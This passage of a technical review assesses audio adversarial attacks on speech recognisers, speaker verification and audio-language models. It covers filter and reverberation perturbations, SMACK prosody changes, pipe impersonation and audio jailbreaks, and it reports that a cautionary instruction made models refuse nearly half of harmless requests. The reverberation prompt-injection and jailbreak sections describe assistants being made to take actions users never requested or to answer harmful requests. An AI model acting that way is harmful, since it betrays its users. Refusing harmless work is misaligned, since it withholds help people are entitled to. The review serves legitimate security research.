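O'Reilly and colleagues still use a norm bound, but they apply it to the filter's settings instead of the waveform. The same change in gain produces a large perturbation in loud speech and a tiny one in a pause, so the bound allows less perturbation in pauses than in loud speech.

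They compared the filter with a version of Qin and colleagues' masked attack, adapted to speaker verification. Both had to work when played in a room, a requirement that usually makes a masked perturbation much noisier. Sixty people recruited online chose which version in each pair sounded more like the original, with 30 people judging each half of the 40 pairs.

| | Masked attack | Adaptive filter |
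|---|---|---|
| Success in simulated rooms | 94.1% | 96.9% |
| Chosen as closer to the original | 34.1% | 65.9% |
| Average L∞ norm of δ | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| Average L2 norm of δ | 1.97 | 6.59 |

The filter attack's perturbation had about 11 times the energy of the masked attack's, but listeners preferred the filter attack by nearly two to one. Ranking the attacks by either norm would have reversed that order.

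O'Reilly and colleagues call this an ABX test, but listeners didn't have to identify an unlabelled recording, as they would in a standard ABX test. The result shows which attack sounded closer to the original, but both may have been easy to distinguish from it. The result also doesn't isolate the effect of filtering, because the two attacks used different loss functions and optimisation methods. Interactive Audio Lab's *Audio Examples* includes a closer comparison, an additive attack that uses the same loss and optimisation method as the filter, but that attack wasn't part of the listening test.

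#### Filtering live speech

*VoiceBlock* (O'Reilly, Bugler and colleagues, 2022) applied the same idea to privacy. Its neural network filters a person's speech during a call so that speaker recognition software can't match it to earlier recordings, while people can still recognise the voice. The filter delays the speech by about 56 ms. Because it adapts to each new stretch of speech, it avoids the main problem with a universal perturbation, which is that the same perturbation has to stay hidden in recordings with pauses in different places.

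VoiceBlock keeps every gain between 0 and 2, so the perturbation can't exceed the original audio's level in any frequency band. Users can set a narrower range. With gains between 0.5 and 1.5, for example, a band's level can fall by up to 6 dB or rise by up to 3.5 dB.

In a listening study, VoiceBlock's changes were significantly less perceptible than those of other anonymisation methods that worked equally well. As with the earlier filter, this doesn't show that the changes were inaudible.

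Filtering can also sound unnatural. The VoiceBlock paper notes that an earlier attack, Kenansville, removes weak frequency components and has to be limited to a few moments to avoid conspicuous artefacts. Gains that change quickly from frame to frame can give a voice the watery sound of a bad internet call.

### Perturbations shaped like reverberation

Reverberation is a long filter that adds a series of weaker, delayed copies of each sound, so the perturbation fades over a few tenths of a second after the voice stops. Some of this tail may outlast the masking from the speech, but listeners are used to hearing reverberation in rooms.

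*Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this effect against audio-language models. In its scenario, a user asks a voice assistant about a recording that an attacker has altered. The recording makes the assistant give a response the attacker chose or take an action the user never requested. Across 13 models and six kinds of misbehaviour, average success rates ranged from 79% to 96%.

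The attack applies a short filter to each 0.2-second section of the recording by convolution, which adds together delayed and scaled copies of the sound. For instance, a single sample of 1,000 filtered with the values (1, 0.5, 0.25) becomes 1,000, 500 and 250. The filters start as the measured response of a real room, and the optimiser then adjusts them. If δ₀ is that room response and ∗ stands for convolution, the penalty on the altered recording x̂ is

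$$\|\hat{x} - x * \delta_0\|_2$$

This is still an L2 norm, but it measures the distance from a reverberant version of the recording instead of from the original, so the attack can add ordinary reverberation without penalty.

Chen and colleagues compared this method with two attacks that add δ directly. The table shows their results for speech. Mel-cepstral distance measures the difference in spectral shape, so lower is better.

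| Measure | Added δ, L∞ bound | Added δ, L2 penalty | Reverberation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNR | 9.9 dB | 22.2 dB | 29.3 dB |
| Mel-cepstral distance | 8.36 | 5.56 | 4.16 |
| PESQ | 1.18 | 2.23 | 3.16 |
| STOI | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.92 |

These scores use different references. Chen and colleagues compared the additive attacks with the original recording but the reverberant attack with a reverberant copy, which they considered fairer. Their choice is reasonable for measuring how well the attack blends into reverberation, but it leaves out the audible effect of the reverberation itself. A single echo at half the original amplitude would reduce the SNR against the original recording to about 6 dB.

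The paper's ethics statement says that the experiments involved no human subjects, so the word "imperceptible" in the title is based on metrics, spectrograms and audio samples posted online. Even with the reverberant reference, the PESQ score is 3.16, well below the maximum of about 4.5. These measurements don't show that the attack is imperceptible, though it may well sound natural.

Chen and colleagues also leave masked attacks out of the comparison, citing *Dompteur* as showing that simple filtering removes them. That may be a reason for an attacker to avoid masking, but how easily a masked attack can be filtered out doesn't affect how it sounds.

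The reverberant attack had its highest SNR, 30.1 dB, in music. Chen and colleagues suggest that reverberation already in the music hides the perturbation. But this attack's SNR was only 0.8 dB higher in music than in speech, while the SNR of the additive attack with an L2 penalty was 5 dB higher. Music therefore seems to help attackers in general, and these results are not evidence of a special advantage for reverberation.

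Four of the signal changes used in *WaveGuard* barely distinguished these recordings from ordinary ones, though Chen and colleagues had to adapt the test because audio-language models don't simply produce transcripts. A detector that examined how strongly the model attended to the audio caught 93% of the attacks, but only 69% after Chen and colleagues adjusted the attack to evade it.

### When the disguise fails

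A background sound arouses suspicion when it doesn't fit the scene, such as birdsong in a call from a windowless office. Even a sound that fits can seem suspicious if it starts and stops with each command, or if the same bird call occurs at the same point in several recordings.

Duan and colleagues' attack can also make its sounds less recognisable. The final version chooses from 50 sounds, can mix them and can shift each by up to 25 semitones, which multiplies or divides its frequencies by about 4.2. A brook might still sound like water after such a shift because it has no clear pitch, but a rooster at four times its normal pitch would probably not sound like a rooster. The method selects sounds by how well they transfer and by their predicted similarity to the original recording, without checking whether they suit the setting. In a later listening study, 45 students rated the finished attack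 above two earlier ones for similarity to the original, but they did not judge whether the background was believable.

Reverberation also has to fit the scene. In an online meeting, one of the settings Chen and colleagues consider, a participant visibly wearing a headset shouldn't sound as if they are in a church. A real room's reverberation stays much the same while someone sits still and talks, whereas the attack uses a different filter every 0.2 seconds. The penalty keeps these filters close to one room's response, but a stronger attack might need filters that differ more, and listeners could then hear the room seem to change in the middle of a word.

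A listener who knows the original may also notice what was added. Someone who took part in a conversation knows whether birds were singing, and a musician may notice extra reverberation on their own track. Anyone with both files could tell them apart in an ABX test if the added background sound were obvious, however natural it seemed. A listener who notices a difference might still blame a different microphone or a poor copy instead of suspecting an attack.

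Testing the disguise requires a control other than the untouched recording. Researchers could add ordinary birdsong or reverberation to the same speech at the same level, then ask listeners who hear only one version whether anything seems wrong. The disguise would have worked if listeners were no more suspicious of the adversarial clips than of the controls. Yakura and colleagues asked a suitable question but had no such controls. In the listening tests of the adaptive filter and of Duan and colleagues' attack, people compared each clip with the original.

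## Attacks that change prosody, voice or wording

Adding birdsong or reverberation leaves the original speech mostly intact. An attacker can instead produce a new version of the speech with different intonation, voice or wording. There may then be no added noise to hide. A norm bound on the waveform also stops being useful, because even a slight change in timing can make the difference between the two waveforms very large.

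### SMACK changes how a sentence is spoken

SMACK, an attack by Yu and colleagues, changes a recording's prosody so that a speech recogniser outputs a phrase the attacker chose, or a speaker recognition system accepts the wrong person. They require that such an attack change something that varies in almost all speech, that the result sound natural, and that people still hear the same words or, if the target is a speaker recognition system, the same speaker.

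Prosody covers how pitch, speed, syllable length and loudness vary in speech. Yu and colleagues compare three recordings of "will you tell me why". The word "tell" lasts 167 ms in the angry version, 186 ms in the happy one and 225 ms in the sad one. All three are normal speech, although their waveforms have little in common.

SMACK uses a speech generator, a neural network trained on about 1,000 hours of English speech. The generator takes three inputs. The text of the original sentence sets the words. A summary of the original recording, which the attack leaves unchanged, captures the speaker's general tone of voice. The prosody vector, a list of numbers, shapes the delivery from moment to moment, but no single number in it controls pitch, speed or loudness.

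The generator combines patterns of prosody that it learned from real speech, so most prosody vectors should produce speech-like audio. SMACK relies on this instead of a norm bound. The attacker can change only the delivery of a whole sentence, not individual samples. Extreme settings can still sound abnormal, for instance if they make the speech too fast.

SMACK searches for a suitable prosody vector in two stages. The first keeps a set of candidates, combines and randomly alters the best ones, and can change their length, since a longer vector gives finer control over the sentence. The second makes small random changes to the best candidate and moves it in the direction that helped most. SMACK works in a black-box setting. It needs only the transcript to attack a speech recogniser, while its attack on speaker recognition also uses the system's confidence score.

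For recognisers, the search scores each candidate partly by how close its transcript is to the target. Yu and colleagues compare the sounds of the words as well as their letters, because two words can be the same number of letter edits from the target but not sound equally like it. "Back" and "ok" are each two edits from "book", for example, but "back" sounds more like it. The rest of the score is NISQA's prediction of sound quality.

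The SMACK paper tests its attack on five speech recognisers, with 500 recordings and five target phrases for each, and on two speaker recognition systems, each with five enrolled speakers. The table's figures for the speaker systems are averages over six kinds of test.

| System | Successful attacks | Average NISQA score | Average number of queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMU Sphinx | 79.7% | 3.23 | 1,386 |
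| DeepSpeech 2 | 88.3% | 3.30 | 1,275 |
| Google | 81.8% | 3.46 | 1,149 |
| iFlytek | 90.6% | 3.20 | 908 |
| Microsoft Azure | 84.2% | 3.34 | 1,067 |
| GMM-UBM (speaker recognition) | 100% | 3.41 | 713 |
| ivector-PLDA (speaker recognition) | 98.3% | 3.33 | 985 |

The commercial services have changed since the paper appeared in 2023. The targets were also easier than the random phrases in Carlini and Wagner's experiment. Yu and colleagues made them by replacing some or all of a sentence's words with others of the same grammatical type, so a target often shared words with the original. Success rates were generally higher when the two phrases shared more sounds. A few attacks worked without any such overlap, such as one that turned "Like who" into "What's wrong", but the researchers list very different phrases as a key limitation. An attacker who can change only the delivery, and must keep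 the speech understandable, has fewer options than one who can change every audio sample.

The NISQA scores are weak evidence of good sound, because the search was designed to raise them. In Duan and colleagues' test, NISQA also matched listeners' ratings only loosely when pitch and speed were altered. Yu and colleagues call an average score of 3.31 comparable to normal speech, but they compare it with a score of 3.37 for a separate collection of emotional speech, not for the recordings they attacked.

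SMACK's advantage over added noise is clearer when someone plays the audio in a room. With the loudspeaker half a metre from the microphone, 57% of SMACK's attacks succeeded, compared with 24% and 34% for two norm-bounded attacks. At two metres, the rates were 30%, 5% and 13%. Room reflections affect the timing and pitch of a sentence much less than the fine detail of its waveform.

### SMACK's listening study

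Yu and colleagues also compared SMACK with norm-bounded attacks in a listening study. They didn't tell participants its purpose, and they used a silent file, a noise file and a speech file to screen out people who weren't paying attention. This left 168 people, most with little or moderate experience of judging speech quality.

In the first part, participants transcribed 12 clips and rated each from 1 (worst) to 5 (best). Four clips came from SMACK, four from Carlini and Wagner's attack, and four from original recordings. In the second part, participants heard 16 pairs of clips, judged whether the same person spoke in both, and rated the quality. In the attacked pairs, one clip was adversarial and the other was genuine speech from the person the attacker wanted to impersonate. The norm-bounded attack in this part was FakeBob, which targets speaker recognition.

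| What people heard | Listeners' error rate | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| **Single clips** | **Words misheard** | |
| Original recording | 2.2% | 3.77 |
| SMACK | 4.7% | 3.58 |
| Carlini and Wagner's attack | 18.8% | 1.89 |
| **Pairs of clips** | **Wrong or unsure about the speaker** | |
| Same speaker, no attack | 9.2% | 3.82 |
| Different speakers, no attack | 4.6% | 3.77 |
| SMACK and the target speaker | 7.8% | 3.61 |
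| FakeBob and the target speaker | 13.6% | 2.17 |

SMACK's ratings are only about 0.2 points below those of the originals, while the norm-bounded attacks are more than 1.5 points lower. With 168 listeners, differences between people are unlikely to explain a gap that large. But the study used only four clips or pairs for each attack, and other clips might have produced a different gap. The Carlini and Wagner clips in this study also seem unusually noisy. Listeners misheard nearly a fifth of the words, whereas in Qin and colleagues' study, listeners reported no background noise in a third of their answers for single clips from the same attack.

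The SMACK study didn't include a masked attack. Listeners in Qin and colleagues' study strongly preferred masking to Carlini and Wagner's method, so SMACK's lead over a masked attack would probably have been smaller.

The ratings are also weaker evidence of naturalness than the paper suggests. Listeners were asked only about quality, although Yu and colleagues describe the ratings as measuring both quality and naturalness. A listener could give a clean recording a high score even if the speaker stressed the wrong word.

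Participants never compared a SMACK clip with its own original, so the study can't show how different the two sounded. The researchers also required an attack on speaker recognition to still sound like the original speaker, but they didn't test this. Participants compared those clips only with the target's voice. They rarely mistook the altered voice for the target's, but that doesn't mean anyone would have recognised the original speaker.

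### Changing a single speech sound

Some attacks distort phonemes, the sounds that distinguish one word from another, such as the "b" in "bat" and the "c" in "cat". In *Hear "No Evil", See "Kenansville"* (2019), researchers distorted only one phoneme at a time in recorded sentences, which could make a recogniser get the whole word wrong. The researchers argue that this has little effect on how well people understand the speech, because the phonemes in their recordings lasted 31 ms on average, or about 1% of a three-second sentence.

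That argument is about comprehension, but a 31 ms fault is long enough to hear as a click or a slurred consonant, and someone listening for it might well notice. The attack also has a modest goal, since any wrong word counts as success.

An attack named for phonemes may still add sound to a recording rather than change the speech itself. *Phonemic Adversarial Attack against Audio Recognition in Real World* (2022) describes a universal perturbation that is added noise, optimised with less data by using recordings rich in different phonemes. *PhantomSound* (2023) injects phoneme-length sounds into a recording. It worked against commercial recognisers, but its search was not guaranteed to find a perturbation that produced a chosen phrase.

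The distinction between adding noise and changing speech is less clear when software analyses the audio. *Impact of Phonetics on Speaker Identity in Adversarial Voice Attack* (Dar, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examines the phonetics of adversarial audio that made DeepSpeech output 16 chosen phrases. It reports systematic patterns, such as consonants replaced by other consonants and vowels shifted towards the neutral sound at the start of "about". The perturbations also moved software measurements of the speaker's identity away from the original. An attack meant to change only the transcript can therefore also change which speaker a recognition system identifies.

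### Speaking through a tube

An attacker can change a voice without any digital processing. In *Tubes Among Us*, Ahmed, Wani and colleagues (2022) had people speak into a microphone through plastic pipes from a hardware store, and speaker recognition systems identified them as someone else.

The throat and mouth already work like a series of connected tubes. The vocal folds produce a buzz, and the shape of the space above them strengthens some frequencies and weakens others. A pipe in front of the mouth adds another filter of the same kind. For a pipe with two open ends, length L and diameter d, the lowest frequency it strengthens is

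$$f_0 = \frac{c}{2(L+0.8d)}$$

where c is the speed of sound, about 343 metres per second. A pipe 40.6 cm long and 3.45 cm wide has an f₀ of about 400 Hz, and it also strengthens multiples of that frequency, such as 800 and 1,200 Hz. Like the digital filters in the previous section, the pipe changes the speech in proportion to its level and adds no steady hiss to the pauses.

A person speaking through a tube can't imitate just anyone, because changing the tube's length and width alters the sound in only a few ways. In simulations with one or two connected tubes, each speaker could pass for about 500 of the 7,205 people one system could recognise. Matches were much more common between people of the same sex.

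Ahmed and colleagues then had 14 volunteers read 50 sentences through three real pipes. On average, 61.6% of the impersonations that the simulation had predicted also worked in practice. Twelve of the volunteers also watched videos of celebrities and tried to imitate them without a pipe, with an average success rate of 6.2%. The comparison favours the pipes because the researchers picked celebrities whom the pipes could already imitate.

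Software that checks whether speech comes from a live person had trouble with recordings of people speaking through pipes, because the speakers were live. When set to accept every ordinary recording, the best of five ready-made detectors also accepted about 77% of the pipe recordings. Retraining it on similar recordings reduced this to 19%, or 22% if the training data left out the three pipes used in the test.

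People were harder to fool. Ahmed and colleagues played 151 online participants ten pairs of recordings each. Three of these paired speech through a pipe with real speech from the person it was meant to imitate. Listeners thought the same person was speaking in 16% of those three pairs and were unsure about another 12%. They correctly told apart two ordinary speakers of the same sex 89% of the time, so they mistook such speakers for the same person at most 11% of the time. The pipe therefore made little difference to people's judgement of who was speaking.

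Listeners rated 63% of the pipe recordings unnatural and 14% natural. Speech without digital noise can therefore still sound unnatural, and Ahmed and colleagues list this as a limitation. It may not matter to an attacker who calls an automated telephone banking system, where no person is listening.

### An "unrestricted" perturbation with a norm bound

Jin, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Whispering Under the Eaves*, use a similar idea to protect phone calls from automatic transcription. Their system, AudioShield, changes the speech so that recognisers mistranscribe it but the listener can still understand it. They list AudioShield and SMACK, but not Carlini and Wagner's attack, as "unrestricted".

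They mean that the result can differ greatly from the original, because no traditional norm limits the difference between the two recordings. AudioShield turns speech into a latent code, a compact set of numbers inside a speech generator. It adds a perturbation to the code and generates new audio from the result. It still uses a norm bound, but applies it to the latent code instead of the waveform. This L∞ bound limits the perturbation to 0.5, because larger changes to the code make the speech sound worse.

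Jin and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument that a small change to the code preserves quality. If τ is the bound and the generator amplifies changes by at most a factor of a, they state that the probability of no output sample changing by more than r is at least

$$1-\min\left(1,\frac{a^2\tau}{r^2}\right)$$

The result is weak at the paper's settings. With τ = 0.5 and a = 1, the guaranteed probability is zero unless r is above about 0.7, on a scale where the largest possible sample is 1. Lowering a would tighten the limit, but even a tight limit on sample values wouldn't show that the speech sounded good, for the same reason that a small norm doesn't make added noise inaudible.

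AudioShield's perturbation is universal, so Jin and colleagues compared it with three other universal perturbations, which add noise to the waveform. They measured quality with NISQA and with ratings from 49 people, who heard five clips from each method and five unaltered ones. The listeners' ratings are better evidence, because Jin and colleagues had also used NISQA to help choose the speech generator and the size of the bound.

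| Method | NISQA, 2,000 clips | Listeners' rating |
|---|---|---|
| AudioShield | 2.45 | 2.91 |
| Three added perturbations | 1.33–1.71 | 1.16–1.56 |

AudioShield clearly sounded better than its rivals, but a rating of 2.91 out of 5 doesn't indicate good speech quality. Unaltered recordings had an average NISQA score of 3.99, but Jin and colleagues compare listeners' ratings only across the four methods, so it's unclear how far AudioShield falls below ordinary speech. The rivals also set a low standard, because universal perturbations are usually loud.

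As with an additive attack, the choice of bound trades sound quality against attack success. With a bound of 0.5, AudioShield made Google's recogniser get at least half the characters wrong on about 91% of clips. Raising the bound to 0.6 lowered the NISQA score from 2.45 to 1.72. In a later test over a Zoom call, 36 people gave the speech an average rating of 3.61, but different people rated different recordings, so this doesn't show that the call improved the sound.

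### Delivery and wording in audio-language models

Attackers have more freedom with audio-language models because they often don't start from someone else's recording. In a jailbreak, the attacker tries to get an answer the model should refuse to give, and can generate speech with any voice, delivery or wording.

*Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* (Feng, Liang and colleagues, 2026) sorts these attacks into four layers. Semantic attacks change what the speaker says. Acoustic attacks change how the speaker says it, including accent, emotion, apparent age and speaking rate. Signal attacks process or perturb the waveform, and embedding attacks alter the model's internal representation of the sound. The researchers tested the first three layers on ten open models, using 100 harmful requests in synthetic speech.

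The table shows average success rates without a defence, with a filter that screens the incoming audio, and with an added instruction telling the model to be careful. The last row shows how often the models refused harmless requests.

| Change to the request | No defence | Filter | Added instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.1% | 4.4% | 0.3% |
| Wording: an explicit jailbreak | 17.6% | 0.4% | 7.3% |
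| Wording: a fictional setting | 37.6% | 16.2% | 9.7% |
| Wording: harmless material around it | 16.5% | 15.2% | 9.3% |
| Delivery, up to 20 attempts | 45.8% | 44.1% | 9.8% |
| Signal processing, up to 20 attempts | 22.3% | 18.9% | 2.2% |
| *Harmless requests refused* | *17.1%* | *30.7%* | *46.1%* |

Delivery has the highest success rate, but it had 20 attempts at each request, while the wording attacks had one. If the attempts were independent, a 3% chance of success on each would be enough to explain the result. Some of the increase over the unchanged request may come from asking again, because that request was tried only once. The result does show that a model can refuse a request in one voice and answer it in another, which matters if an attacker can keep trying.

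The filter stopped almost all the explicit jailbreaks but had little effect on attacks that changed the delivery. This fits a filter that responds mainly to suspicious content, which a change of accent or emotion doesn't add. The added instruction worked better against changes of delivery, but it also led the model to refuse nearly half of all harmless requests.

We can't tell from these results how changed delivery compares with an optimised perturbation. Feng and colleagues include such perturbations in the signal layer, but their experiment used ordinary processing instead, such as changes of speed, pitch or reverberation. They also didn't measure naturalness, artefacts or whether the speaker still sounded like the same person. Generated speech with an exaggerated emotion might get an answer from the model and still sound absurd to a human listener.

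### Natural speech that is plainly different

Tests of naturalness and similarity can give opposite results for these attacks. A listener who hears the angry version of "will you tell me why" by itself, and later the sad one, could give both top marks for naturalness. But in an ABX test with the two versions, almost everyone would tell them apart every time.

Both results are valid, but they matter for different listeners. A stranger who overhears a voice command can judge only whether it sounds like a normal person. The speaker's colleagues may know that she never talks like that, and an editor with the original file will immediately notice the changed timing.

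Changing the prosody can also change what a sentence means without changing its words. "She left at ten" is a statement if the pitch falls at the end and a question if it rises. Stressing "she" suggests that somebody else stayed. Listeners would transcribe all these versions identically, so the word error rates in SMACK's study can't show such a change.

Yu and colleagues found that speech quality fell as the target phrase got longer, because the attack had to control prosody in more detail. The NISQA score was 3.70 for "turn off the light" and 2.95 for "make a credit card payment". Generated speech can also have its own artefacts, such as a metallic tone or an odd rhythm. A detector of synthetic speech classified 113 of 120 SMACK clips as genuine, but this shows only that the detector missed them. Yu and colleagues did not ask listeners whether a person or a machine was speaking.

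### Whether a changed message still counts

Yu and colleagues count an attack on a speech recogniser as an adversarial example only if people hear the same words before and after it. They explicitly exclude even synonyms. If an attacker changes "large" to "big" and the recogniser writes "big", the recogniser has made no mistake. On this view, an adversarial example must expose a difference between what people hear and what the recogniser transcribes from the same audio.

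The taxonomy by Feng and colleagues supports the opposite answer, because it lists changed wording alongside changed sound as a way to attack a model. An audio-language model's task is to respond, and it should refuse a harmful request however the speaker phrases it. If it complies with a reworded request that has the same aim, it has failed. Feng and colleagues call these attacks jailbreaks, though, and use "adversarial signal" only for optimised changes to the waveform.

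Both answers fit the more general rule that an attack must not change the correct output. An attack on a speech recogniser must keep the words, and an attack on speaker recognition must keep the speaker. Speech through a pipe therefore qualifies as an attack on speaker recognition, however strange it sounds, because the attacker is still the one talking. An attack on an assistant that should refuse harmful requests must keep the aim of the request.

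A request's aim is much harder to check than its transcript. A request set in a story may really be a request for a story, and the same framing would fool some people, so the model may not have misheard anything. Feng and colleagues used a language model to judge whether the answers were harmful, which doesn't establish whether the request kept its original aim. Their acoustic layer also includes some translations into another language, which count as changes of delivery even though they replace every word.

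Keeping the words the same isn't always enough either. Yu and colleagues wrote their rule for recognisers that output only text, where a statement and a question with the same words have the same correct transcript. An audio-language model can also respond to tone of voice. If an attacker turns "she left at ten" into a question and the model answers it, the model has responded correctly to the new recording, even though the words haven't changed.
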